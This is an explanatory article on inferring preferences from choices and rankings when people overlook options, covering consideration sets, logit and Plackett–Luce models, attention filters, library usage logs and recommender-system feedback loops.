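# Inferring Preferences from Rankings When People Overlook Options

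## Choices, rankings and the set of options a person considers

Preference inference means working out what people value from what they choose or how they rank things. Economists do it with purchases, marketers with surveys, and developers of AI systems with the ratings people give a model's answers. The usual methods assume that a person has looked at every option and picked the one they like best. But people often overlook options, so an option they didn't choose may be one they dislike or one they never considered.

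In *Collective Narcissism* (2018), Putnam, Ross and colleagues surveyed 2,898 Americans about how they see their country's history. One task was to name, in order, the three US states that had contributed most to that history, without a list to choose from. Someone who wrote Virginia, Massachusetts and New York did not necessarily judge that Missouri had contributed less, because Missouri may not have come to mind.

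People can also fail to recall something they know. Hauser (2011), in *A marketing science perspective on recognition-based heuristics (and the fast-and-frugal paradigm)*, describes asking business students to name brands of deodorant. They rarely get past three, but they recognise twenty or more when he reads out a list. The gap is large, though this is a classroom observation and not a controlled experiment. Americans recall about half of the US presidents when given a blank sheet, according to the psychologist Henry Roediger, who also worked on the states survey, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Americans Recognize ‘Past Presidents’ Who Never Were*.

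### Revealed preference and its hidden premise

The states question challenges the idea of revealed preference. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced this idea in 1938 to remove utility from the theory of consumer choice, since the term then still suggested a psychological quantity that nobody could observe. He complained that economists had rejected the concept but kept traces of it in their most modern work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his remedy was to define preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Few economists went that far, and by 1947 even Samuelson accepted that the two approaches could complement each other, according to course notes by the economist Alan Isaac. The idea survived as a rule of inference: if a person chooses x when y is also available, the person prefers x to y.

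Inferring that a person prefers x to y because she chose x when y was available assumes that she considered y, though people who make this inference seldom say so. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who reads only the first page of search results and takes the best item on it. If her favourite item is on page two, an observer who knows only that both items were available will wrongly conclude that she prefers the one she took, even though her preference is stable and she acts on it. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) makes the same point with the example of a person who picks an orange when an apple is also available. The meaning of that choice depends on whether the person noticed the apple, but ordinary choice data record only that the person picked the orange.

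Inattention may not show up in the data as inconsistent choices. Economists test for consistency using a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that if a person picks x from a large set, they should pick x again when the set shrinks but still contains x. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) states the standard result that someone who makes a single choice from every possible set passes this test exactly when some preference ordering accounts for all the choices.

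A person who always overlooks the same option can also pass the consistency test. Suppose a diner never notices the soup on a menu that lists anything else, and always orders the best of the other dishes. The diner's choices are perfectly consistent, and the ordering that explains them ranks soup last. Of the three separate assumptions that Rubinstein and Salant list behind the standard approach, the test checks only that the choices fit some preference ordering. It doesn't check that the chooser correctly identifies the available options, or that the ordering matches what the person really wants.

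An observer who stops assuming that people consider every available option needs another assumption about attention or more evidence. Without either, a person might have ignored everything except the chosen option every time. As Masatlioglu and colleagues point out, nothing about preference could then be inferred from any choice.

### Menus, consideration sets and defaults

Two terms help separate taste from attention. A *menu* is the full set of options available to a person, including any the person overlooks. In the survey, the menu is all fifty states. The *consideration set* is the part of the menu that the person weighs before choosing or ranking.

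A person can see an option without considering it. Rubinstein and Salant describe a decision maker who receives the files of two candidates, piled alphabetically, and takes the top one regardless of the contents. An observer would conclude that this person prefers candidate A to candidate B, but the person considered neither candidate and just liked to take the top file.

The *consideration probability* of an option is the chance that it enters the consideration set. If three respondents in ten think of Delaware before they answer, Delaware's consideration probability is 0.3, regardless of how much they like it. The *default option* is the outcome when a person picks nothing from the menu, such as when a shopper leaves the store without buying anything. Some data have no default option. In the survey's ranking task, only answers that name three states count, so the data include nobody who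 could think of only two.

*Utility* here means a number that represents how much a person values an option. It is a weaker notion than the psychological quantity that Samuelson wanted to eliminate, because only differences between utilities matter, for a reason the formulas below show.

### From utilities to choices and rankings

People do not always make the same choice when offered the same options again. In 1960 the economists Block and Marschak, whom Caplin quotes, gave two reasons why someone might choose option a one day and option b another. The person may have trouble perceiving what the options are like, or may perceive them well and find them almost equally desirable. Block and Marschak called these causes perceptibility and desirability, and warned that records of choices might not be enough to separate them. The standard statistical models describe the variation with probabilities,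 without separating its causes.

The basic model for a single choice is the *logit* rule. Each option i has a utility $u_i$, and the exponential $e^{u_i}$ serves as its weight. The chance that a person picks i from a set C is the weight of i as a share of the total weight in C:

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{u_j}}$$

With only two options in the set, the rule becomes the *Bradley–Terry model* of paired comparisons:

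$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

Dividing the chance of i by the chance of j gives odds of $e^{u_i-u_j}$, so the logarithm of the odds is the difference in utility. A difference of 0.69 means the person prefers i to j two times out of three, and a difference of 1.39 means four times out of five.

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Adding 5 to every utility in the formula multiplies every weight by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged, so even a billion comparisons could not distinguish utilities of 1 and 0 from utilities of 6 and 5. The difference of 1 can be read from the log odds, provided that the person considered both options each time. Differences in utility are therefore identified under this condition, but levels are not identified even then.

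The *Plackett–Luce model* extends the logit rule to rankings. The person picks a first item, removes it, picks a second from what remains, and carries on until the list has k places. For a ranking $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_k$ from the set C, the probability is the product of the successive choices:

$$P(r \mid C) = \prod_{m=1}^{k} \frac{e^{u_{r_m}}}{\sum_{j \in C \setminus \{r_1,\ldots,r_{m-1}\}} e^{u_j}}$$

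The denominator at each step includes only the items still unranked. Economists often call the same model the rank-ordered logit. Aoki-Sherwood, Bregou and colleagues (2025) note in *When the Universe is Too Big* that it is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model when only two items are ranked.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose Virginia has a utility of 1.39, Massachusetts 0.69 and Delaware 0, which gives them weights of 4, 2 and 1. A respondent who considers only these three states ranks Virginia first with probability 4/7. Massachusetts then has a 2/3 chance of coming second, and Delaware is certain to come third. The whole ranking has probability 4/7 × 2/3 × 1 = 8/21, or about 0.38.

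Now suppose that Pennsylvania, with a weight of 3, also came to the respondent's mind but did not make the list. Its weight adds 3 to every denominator:

| Place | State | Three states considered | Pennsylvania considered too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virginia | 4/7 | 4/10 |
| 2 | Massachusetts | 2/3 | 2/6 |
| 3 | Delaware | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| Whole ranking | | 8/21 ≈ 0.38 | 1/30 ≈ 0.03 |

A person with the same tastes is about eleven times as likely to give the same list if Pennsylvania never came to mind. Analysts who fit the model usually include the whole menu in the denominators of its choice probabilities. If the menu has fifty states and the respondent thought of perhaps a dozen, most of the states in those denominators are ones the respondent never considered.

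### Consider, then choose

The idea that people narrow their options before comparing them predates the term "consideration set". Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality (how people decide with limited time, memory and ability to calculate), observed in 1957 that considering all the alternatives is as hard for a decision maker as comparing them. Marketing researchers took up the idea, and Howard and Sheth wrote in 1969 of an "evoked set" of brands. Masatlioglu and colleagues trace the term "consideration set" to a 1977 paper by Wright and Barbour.

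Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, describe the process as having at least two stages. Faced with many brands, a shopper uses some simple rule to screen them down to a few and then chooses among those few. In symbols, the chance that a person ends up with option i is

$$P(i) = \sum_{C} P(C)\, P(i \mid C)$$

where P(C) is the chance that the person's consideration set is C, and P(i | C) is the chance of choosing i from it, for instance by the logit rule. Sets without i contribute nothing. The sum is simple to write and awkward to use, because fifty states allow more than a quadrillion different consideration sets and the data seldom say which one a respondent had in mind.

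Hauser and Wernerfelt collected published figures on how many brands shoppers consider. Shoppers considered a median of four shampoos when more than thirty were on sale. Hauser and Wernerfelt put the usual number of cars at two to five out of more than 160, although their table includes an American study with a median of 8.1. Most other product categories fall between about two and seven brands. These numbers are rough because researchers have measured consideration in different ways. Some figures are counts of the brands that people bought over one or two years. Such a count misses a brand that a shopper always considers but never buys, and it combines brands that the shopper may have considered on separate occasions. Still, no plausible correction would raise the median for shampoo from four to nearly thirty.

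Considering only a few options can be rational. The economist George Stigler argued in 1961 that a rational buyer stops searching once the likely gain from another look no longer justifies the effort. In his theory, though, the buyer ends the search with a single best brand, while real shoppers continue to consider several. Hauser and Wernerfelt account for this by letting a brand's value vary from one occasion to the next. A shopper who already considers n brands adds another if the expected value of the best of n + 1 exceeds that of the best of n by enough to justify the effort of thinking about one more.

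Their example is retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin. In made-up numbers, an ordinary red is worth 10 at every dinner, while retsina is worth 4 at nine dinners out of ten and 16 at the tenth, when the guests and the food are Greek. Retsina averages 5.2, but a host who considers both wines and picks the better one each time averages 10.6. Retsina is therefore worth considering if the effort of doing so lowers the value of each dinner by less than 0.6. A drinker who follows this rule will consider retsina, which is usually worse than the red, but ignore a wine that is better than retsina on average and never the best choice. Whether an option is in a person's consideration set is therefore a poor guide to how much they value it overall.

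Knowing these sets helps predict what people choose. Hauser and Wernerfelt cite a 1978 analysis by Hauser in which knowing which brands a person considered accounted for 78 percent of the explainable uncertainty in people's choices. A logit model built on the person's stated preferences between pairs of brands accounted for the remaining 22 percent. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) also report that models with a consideration stage often predict better than models without one.

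The 78 percent figure from 1978 reflects taste as well as attention. A shopper who tried a brand last year and hated it will leave it out of this year's consideration set, so taste affects the choice before any comparison that a logit model could pick up. We therefore can't conclude that attention matters four times as much as taste. The figure also comes from deodorants, which are cheap and which people buy often, so it may not hold for other products.

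Hauser describes a large American car manufacturer whose brands nearly all consumers could name without prompting. Between half and two-thirds of them would not consider buying one of its cars, partly because of their experience with its older vehicles. The new models earned excellent independent ratings, but the people who had ruled the company out never looked at them closely enough to see that they had improved.

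## How an overlooked option comes to look unwanted

Neither a buyer who ruled out a car maker years ago nor a reader who never came across a book leaves any trace in the records. Hacettepe University in Turkey gave its readers access to 35,624 ebooks before deciding which ones to buy, and the logs show use of only 2,462. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias (2026), in *Retrievable but Unencountered*, review this collection and three others, in which between 39 and 93 percent of titles went unused, and argue that the logs can't show the unused titles were unwanted. A library's log records a title only when a reader acts on it, so it has no entry for a book that appeared in a list of results and got no click, or for one that no search ever brought up.

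### Reasons for absence

A book can be missing from a reader's loans for at least five reasons:

- The library did not have it.
- The library had it, but it never appeared on the reader's screen.
- It appeared on the screen and the reader did not notice it.
- The reader noticed it and ruled it out with a quick rule, such as skipping anything more than ten years old.
- The reader weighed it against other books and preferred one of those.

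Only the last reason is clear evidence that the reader values the book less. At Hacettepe every title was open to every reader, which rules out only the first reason. The second is a lack of *exposure*, meaning that the option was never presented to the person. Exposure is necessary for noticing an option but doesn't guarantee it. The log can also be wrong. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias cite a comparison of two systems that counted downloads of the same 11,000 or so open-access books and chapters. One counted 3.6 million and the other 1.6 million.

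Leaving aside books that readers obtain elsewhere, the chance that a reader uses a book is a product of steps:

$$P(\text{used}) = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{shown}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{noticed})$$

Suppose one reader in fifty sees a book, half of those notice it, and everyone who notices it borrows it. Everyone sees and notices a second book, and one reader in a hundred borrows it. Both books have a usage rate of 1 percent, even though readers who notice the first book are 100 times as likely to borrow it as readers who notice the second.

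The early steps can matter a good deal. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias cite a study of about 21,000 printed books in which those at eye level were used inside the library about 2.3 times as often as those on the bottom shelf. This is a correlation, but academic libraries usually shelve by subject, so there is no obvious reason for the better books to be at eye level.

Exclusions made by quick rules are hard to interpret, because they are evidence of low value only to the extent that the rule tracks what the person values. Masatlioglu and colleagues list several rules that people use, such as considering only the three cheapest suppliers, or only the bikes sold at the shop with the largest range. Someone who skips the fourth-cheapest supplier has at least rejected it for its price, which buyers care about, but the cyclist has ruled out the bikes in every other shop without learning anything about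 them. Masatlioglu and colleagues also repeat a marketing account in which sales of Sprite rose dramatically after the company repositioned it from a lemon-lime drink to a soda, a more popular category. If the account is right, many people had been passing over Sprite because of its category. It is only an anecdote, though, and a relaunch usually comes with advertising, which could also have raised sales.

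### A worked example

Suppose a library app offers two novels, A and B, and each reader borrows at most one. Readers like A more. Its weight in the logit rule is 4 and B's is 1, so a reader who considers both borrows A four times out of five. But A's consideration probability is only 0.2, while B's is 0.9, and readers consider each novel independently of the other. A reader who considers neither borrows nothing and leaves no record.

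| Reader considers | Chance | Borrows A | Borrows B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Only B | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0 | 0.720 |
| Both | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.144 | 0.036 |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | no record | no record |
| All recorded loans | 0.92 | 0.164 | 0.756 |

Novel A accounts for 0.164/0.92 of the recorded loans, or about 18 percent. Readers prefer A by 4 to 1, but an analyst who assumes that every reader considered both novels will divide 0.756 by 0.164 and conclude that they prefer B by about 4.6 to 1. On the utility scale, the true difference is 1.39 in A's favour and the estimate is 1.53 in B's favour, so both the direction and the size are wrong. The estimate favours B because the 72 percent of readers who considered only B far outnumber the 18 percent who compared the two, and the log does not record who is in which group.

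A second library could have readers who all consider both novels and prefer B by 4.6 to 1. Novel A would again get 1/5.6 of the loans, or about 18 percent, so the two libraries' logs would look the same. An analyst at either library could estimate A's share to within about 0.8 percentage points from ten thousand loans, and to within 0.08 from a million, but the logs would still not identify the readers' preference. A larger sample would only make the analyst at the first library more confident of a false answer.

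Counting the visits that end without a loan would help a little. If 8 percent of visits ended that way, we could rule out the second library, where every visit ends with a loan. We could not rule out a third library, where readers consider A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.84, and prefer B by 4 to 1. There too, 16.4 percent of visits end with a loan of A, 75.6 percent with a loan of B and 8 percent with nothing.

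Nor can an analyst work out what readers notice from knowing what they like. Suppose the first analyst learns from another source that readers prefer A by 4 to 1. Consideration probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 fit the recorded loans, but so do 0.223 and 1. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues prove that this problem remains for any number of options and rankings of any length, although rankings can narrow the range of possible values. They also show why we can't infer attention directly from how often an option comes first. If five options are equally good and equally likely to be considered, each comes first in 20 percent of the recorded rankings, whether its consideration probability is 0.9 or 0.01.

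### Random error, false beliefs and indifference

Random error might seem able to explain why readers so often take the novel they like less. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, set out the usual account. The total utility of an option is a fixed part plus a random error,

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

and the person picks the option with the highest total. The error stands for whatever the analyst can't observe, such as the reader's mood that evening. The logit rule follows if the errors have a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution, called the Gumbel distribution.

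Error of this kind can move a 4 to 1 preference for A towards an even split, but it can't produce a majority for B. If the errors for both novels come from the same distribution, a reader who compares the two will choose the better one more than half the time, however large the errors are. Inattention can produce a majority for B, because readers who never consider A can't choose it, even if they would have liked it far more.

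A false belief about an option differs from inattention. A reader who judges from its cover that book A is dull has considered and rejected it, and pointing it out will not change that choice until the reader learns what the book is like. A false belief about which options are available, however, works like inattention. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a person who wrongly believes that the options she is aware of are the only ones available. She never considers the others, so removing them would not affect her choice.

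If readers liked both novels equally and gave them equal attention, loans would split evenly. But if A and B have equal weights in the table and the consideration probabilities stay at 0.2 and 0.9, A's share of recorded loans falls to 12 percent. An analyst who ignored attention would report a preference for B of more than 7 to 1 among readers who have no preference.

A librarian could tell most of these cases apart by handing readers both novels and asking them to look at each before choosing. If inattention was the cause, readers would choose A 80 percent of the time, and if they were indifferent, they would choose it half the time. If they still chose A only 18 percent of the time, they either prefer B or have a false belief about A, and the librarian would have to correct any false belief to find out which.

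### When the estimate decides what people see

An app that ranks books by their share of loans would move A further down the page. Suppose this halves A's consideration probability, to 0.1, and changes nothing else. A's share of recorded loans falls to 9 percent, and B now seems the favourite by 10 to 1. If the app responds by halving A's consideration probability again, the figures become 4.5 percent and 21 to 1. Readers' tastes have not changed, but each new batch of data seems to confirm the app's last decision to move A down.

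Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, songs or products each user sees, can create this loop when they learn from choices that their own earlier recommendations influenced. Krause and Oosterhuis call the resulting distortion exposure bias. The strength of the loop depends on the ranking rule. According to *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), when a platform ranks posts by overall popularity, the correlation between a post's early reactions and its later exposure reaches 0.98 within the post's first hours. Under collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories liked, the correlation stays below 0.03.

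In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated the loop over two years, starting from real Amazon purchases and retraining each recommender every month. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally and close to 1 when a few products take almost all the sales. With one recommender, the coefficient was 0.71 when shoppers ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they bought only from the recommended list. In another comparison, when 80 percent of choices came from recommendations instead of 20 percent, sales of the top product, coffee, were 36 percent higher, and sales of the other products in the example were up to 86.4 percent lower. The changes were much milder with listening data from the music site Last.fm. The 0.95 is also an extreme case, because simulated shoppers who buy only from the list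 pick items in proportion to the recommender's scores, and their tastes play no direct part.

A field experiment gives better evidence about real people. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a 2022 campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had received one, so the boost added at most one clip to a feed of about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the first group received a clip, compared with 2 percent of the second.

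Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign instead of falling, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and so had rarely shown them any. Those users then had few chances to correct the estimate, which is why the paper calls such feedback "self-censoring". The clips supplied the missing evidence, and the recommender changed what it showed afterwards.

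Several results fit this explanation. Treated users' feeds shifted towards the kinds of video that celebrity fans already watched, and the shift lasted after the campaign. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking did not cover, did not change. The platform is also well suited to isolating exposure, because each video fills the screen and plays automatically, so users are almost certain to notice it.

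This evidence is not conclusive, however. Treated users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within categories, but they can't rule out that the celebrities simply advertised the platform. Their theory predicts the largest changes among users who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates show this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The implied effect on people who saw a clip because of the boost is a 93 percent rise in late-night use, which is a lot to attribute to one short video. Watching more videos late at night also doesn't necessarily mean that someone values them more than sleep.

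Showing neglected items more often does not always break the loop. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports two-week experiments on YouTube Music's home page, where the ranking model continually retrains on the past four weeks of activity. When new releases had their scores boosted, users initially saw more of them. But many users did not click, the rest of the system reacted to that, and the extra showings disappeared within days.

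A correction for position on the screen did more. Ranganathan and colleagues trained the model to estimate separately how much an item's place on the page affected clicks, then left that estimate out when ranking. Engagement with music that was new to the listener rose by 4.70 percent, and the least-shown fifth of items were shown 9.2 percent more often. Some of this music had apparently ranked low because of where the app had placed it. Overall engagement with the home page did not change detectably. Engagement with songs and albums in their first week fell by 3.4 percent, so the correction did not help every neglected item.

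People may not want a neglected item even when they see it. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that the ranking model at Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, overestimated the appeal of some content that it had rarely shown. In a controlled test, simply showing more such content brought no significant gain, and engagement tended to fall.

A system can at least keep a lack of evidence separate from evidence of dislike. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this. Its engineers estimate an upper limit on the share of people who would respond well to an item. They count the item as unengaging only when that limit falls below a threshold, and as a success once it has enough positive responses. They label everything else "under-explored". An item with no positive responses after ten showings could still appeal to as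 many as 26 percent of people, at 95 percent confidence. If it still has none after a thousand showings, the limit is 0.3 percent. These limits assume that people notice what the site shows them. As Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias point out, a showing is only an opportunity to notice, and a thousand showings at the bottom of a page may include very few in which anyone considered the item.

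## What a change in the available options reveals

An observer could not separate taste from attention using the library logs, partly because the libraries always offered the same two novels. The observer can learn more by watching what people choose when the available options change. If a restaurant runs out of fish and a regular customer switches from pasta to soup, the switch is a clue to both what the customer had noticed and what they like.

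A change in the available options gives us a clue about preferences only if we assume something about attention. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that without such an assumption, every pattern of choices fits every preference ordering, however many menus we observe.

### Attention filters

Masatlioglu and colleagues make one assumption about how attention responds to the menu. Write S for the menu and Γ(S) for the person's consideration set. The rule Γ is an *attention filter* if

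$$\Gamma(S \setminus \{y\}) = \Gamma(S) \quad \text{whenever } y \notin \Gamma(S)$$

The assumption is that removing an option the person was not considering does not change the consideration set. It does not specify which options people notice or why.

If a person wrongly believes that she knows all the available options, removing one she overlooked doesn't change which ones she considers, because she can't react to losing an option she never knew about. The same should be true of someone who decides deliberately what to inspect. If she thought only a and b worth inspecting when the menu was a, b, c and d, losing d gives her no reason to inspect c, which she could have inspected before. It is also true of people who follow many rules of thumb, such as looking only at the cheapest car, the safest car and the one that uses the least fuel.

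The assumption can fail on a crowded shelf, where removing a box that a shopper had overlooked may bring a jar behind it into view. It can also fail when the menu itself carries information. For instance, a short wine list may make a diner suspect that the cellar is poor and look at the beers instead.

Suppose the assumption holds, and a person chooses x from a menu that includes y but chooses something else once y is removed. If she had not been considering y, her consideration set would have stayed the same and x would still have been the best option in it. Her choice changed, so she must have been considering y. Since she chose x over y, she prefers x to y.

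Masatlioglu and colleagues apply this to choices that seem to go round in a circle. In restaurant terms, a diner orders pasta when the menu offers pasta, fish and soup. Offered two dishes at a time, the same diner takes pasta over fish, fish over soup, and soup over pasta. No preference ordering can explain these orders if the diner always considers everything. With inattention, several orderings can, and here are two of them:

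| On the menu | Diner orders | Dishes considered if the true order is soup, pasta, fish | Dishes considered if the true order is pasta, fish, soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta, fish, soup | Pasta | Pasta, fish | All three |
| Pasta, fish | Pasta | Both | Both |
| Fish, soup | Fish | Fish | Both |
| Pasta, soup | Soup | Both | Soup |

Removing fish from the full menu changes the diner's order from pasta to soup. Under any explanation that uses an attention filter, the diner must therefore have considered fish and preferred pasta to it. We can't tell from the orders whether soup is the diner's favourite or least favourite dish.

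### What the theorems say

Masatlioglu and colleagues treat a preference as revealed only if it holds in every combination of ordering and attention filter that fits the choices. They prove in their first theorem that we can find all such preferences by using the reasoning above and linking the results into chains. If removing y shows that someone prefers x to y, and removing z shows that she prefers y to z, then she prefers x to z.

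A second theorem shows when someone must have overlooked an option and when she must have considered it. If she chooses y while x is available, and her other choices reveal that she prefers x to y, she must have overlooked x. The library needed this inference to tell overlooked options from unwanted ones. Showing that she considered an option is easier. She considered whatever she chose and any option whose removal changes her choice. This conclusion also holds for another menu if she makes the same choice from it and the two menus differ only by options that she is known to prefer to that choice and must therefore have overlooked.

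Before using these results, an observer needs to check whether the choices fit the model. Under the standard consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, any group of options contains a best one, which the person must pick from any menu that includes it unless she picks something outside the group. Masatlioglu and colleagues weaken the condition so that it applies only to menus where removing the best option would change the choice, since only then do we know that she considered it. A person's choices satisfy the weaker condition exactly when the preferences they reveal never form a circle, and a third theorem shows that the model can then explain the choices.

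This test is lenient. With three options, no pattern of choices can fail it, because only removals from the full menu can reveal a preference, and any preference they reveal is for the same option. With more options, people can fail, but passing does not prove that inattention explains their choices. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many other models of choice are equivalent to special cases of this one, so a different mental process may have produced the same choices.

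Shoppers who choose x over y sometimes switch to y when a third product appears that is clearly worse than y. This well-known marketing finding is called the attraction effect, and the inferior product is called a decoy. Removing the decoy changes the choice from y back to x, so the model implies, correctly, that the shopper prefers y to the decoy. It does not determine whether the shopper prefers x or y. The shopper may prefer y but notice it only when the decoy draws attention to that part of the shelf. But psychologists have also suggested that the decoy gives people a reason to choose y, in which case they may have considered both products all along.

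### The supermarket with two aisles

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule for judging what makes people better off. The rule requires no assumptions about attention. Roughly, it counts y as better than x if a person sometimes chooses y when x is available and never chooses x when y is available. Masatlioglu and colleagues construct a case in which this rule gets the preference backwards.

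A supermarket sells four products, x, y, z and t, in two aisles that hold two products each. The products x and y come in boxes too large to share an aisle. The manager fills the first aisle before using the second, always puts y and z in the first aisle when they are in stock, and puts t there only if space remains after placing everything else. One customer likes t best, then x, then z, then y. She visits only the first aisle and buys the product she likes best there.

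| In stock | In the first aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |
| x, y | y | y |

She never buys x when y is in stock, because x is then always in the second aisle. She buys y when the shop has only x and y. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore implies that y is better for her than x, even though she prefers x.

The method based on attention filters gets this right. Removing y from the full stock changes her purchase from z to x, so she prefers z to y. Removing z as well changes it from x to t, so she prefers x to z. She therefore prefers x to y, and must have overlooked x whenever she bought y with x in stock. But no change in stock reveals where t belongs in her ordering, even though t is her favourite.

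The example is artificial, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that an observer should take it into account if a person believes she is choosing from a different set of options from the one she actually has. But purchase records alone don't show when a person believes this. The attention-filter method succeeds here because taking a product out of the second aisle never changes what is in the first, so the manager's rules happen to satisfy the method's assumption.

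### Consistent choices reveal nothing

All these inferences start from a choice that changes when an unchosen option disappears. This never happens if a person's choices are perfectly consistent, like those of the diner who never notices the soup, so an observer who allows for inattention can infer nothing about that person's preferences.

Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest stronger assumptions or extra evidence for such cases. If people always consider at least two options, then someone who chooses from a pair must have considered both, and her choices from all the pairs reveal her whole ordering. Tracking a shopper's eyes could show that she looked at an option she did not buy. A survey that establishes one preference can help researchers infer others, because it may show that she overlooked something or complete a chain of preferences.

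### When attention varies from one occasion to the next

The attention filter assumes that a person facing the same menu always considers the same options. But people may notice a dish on Monday and miss it on Tuesday. This variation makes a single choice harder to interpret, but it also lets an observer learn more from how often the person chooses each option.

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, give each option a fixed consideration probability, which doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. The person considers each option independently of the others and chooses the best of those she considers. If she considers none, she ends up with the default option. She therefore chooses option a when she considers it and misses everything better:

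$$p(a, S) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \in S,\; b \succ a} \bigl(1-\gamma(b)\bigr)$$

Here γ(a) is the probability that she considers a, and b ≻ a means that she prefers b to a. Unlike in the logit rule, her preferences are fixed, and all the randomness in her choices comes from which options she considers.

Suppose a shopper prefers x to y, but considers x with probability 0.3 and y with probability 0.8. She buys x whenever she considers it, which is 30 percent of the time. She buys y when she considers it and misses x, which is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of the time. On the remaining 14 percent of visits she buys nothing.

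| On the shelf | Buys x | Buys y | Buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| y only | – | 80% | 20% |
| x only | 30% | – | 70% |

Changes in sales show that the shopper prefers x to y, even though she buys y more often. Taking x off the shelf raises purchases of y from 56 to 80 percent, because she had sometimes considered both and chosen x. Taking y off the shelf leaves purchases of x unchanged, because she never chose y when she had also considered x. In this model, adding an option always reduces the sales of worse options and never affects the sales of better ones.

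A logit model fitted to the first row, with buying nothing as a third option, divides the sales of a missing product among the remaining options in proportion to their shares. It correctly predicts that y's share will rise to 80 percent when x is removed. But it also predicts that x's share will rise to 68 percent when y is removed, and x's share actually stays at 30 percent.

Choice frequencies can also settle questions that single choices leave open, as an earlier version of the paper by Manzini and Mariotti (2012) explains. In the restaurant example, we could not tell whether the diner preferred pasta or soup. Under this model, the diner prefers soup if they order pasta more often when soup is taken off the menu, and prefers pasta if the frequency stays the same. Random attention can even lead someone with consistent preferences to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A most of the time.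 In Manzini and Mariotti's example, the person considers the best option least often and the worst option most often.

### What the default option contributes

In this model, people choose nothing only when they consider nothing, so how often they choose nothing is direct evidence about attention. If x is the only product on the shelf and the shopper buys nothing 70 percent of the time, the probability that the shopper considers x is 0.3.

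An observer who never sees x alone can still calculate this from three pairs. Write $d_{xy}$ for the chance that the shopper picks nothing from the pair x and y. This is the chance of missing x times the chance of missing y, so the other two consideration probabilities cancel out of the following expression:

$$\gamma(x) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{d_{xy}\, d_{xz}}{d_{yz}}}$$

Suppose a product z, with a consideration probability of 0.5, is added. The shopper picks nothing 14 percent of the time when offered x and y, 35 percent when offered x and z, and 10 percent when offered y and z. The square root of 0.14 × 0.35 / 0.10 is 0.7, which again gives a consideration probability of 0.3 for x. The calculation uses no information about her preferences or how often she buys each product.

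The same idea would help with the libraries, where tastes vary as well as attention. Two of them had identical records, including visits without a loan, even though their readers had opposite tastes. Readers considered novel A with probability 0.2 in the first library and 0.5 in the second. If each library withdrew B for a month, readers would borrow A on 20 percent of visits to the first and 50 percent of visits to the second. Withdrawing A instead would show how often readers consider B. Together with the original loans, these two probabilities would determine readers' tastes.

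However, Manzini and Mariotti's rule for inferring the order of preference would not work in either library. Readers there sometimes prefer A and sometimes B, so withdrawing either novel would increase loans of the other.

The calculation also depends on attention staying the same when the menu changes. If readers in the first library looked harder once B was gone, and A's consideration probability rose to 0.5, they would borrow A on 50 percent of visits there too. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if consideration probabilities can change freely with the menu, their model fits any choice frequencies with any preference ordering, as long as people sometimes choose each option and sometimes choose nothing. They defend fixed probabilities by citing a study of household purchases that found little correlation between considering one brand and considering another. That is some support for independence,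 but it doesn't show that people pay no more attention to each brand when there are fewer of them.

The probabilities also may not measure attention at all. Manzini and Mariotti note that the same choices could come from a person who considers everything but is only sometimes in the mood for each option. No record of choices can distinguish this person from one who overlooks options, but the two would react differently if a waiter mistakenly brought a better dish than the one they ordered. The person who had overlooked it would be pleased, and the person who wasn't in the mood for it would not.

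### Choices without a recorded default

Shops record sales but seldom record the visitors who considered nothing and left. Without those visits, x and y make up 35 and 65 percent of recorded purchases, and either product always makes up 100 percent when it is alone on the shelf. Manzini and Mariotti show that records for two options are then consistent with preferring either one.

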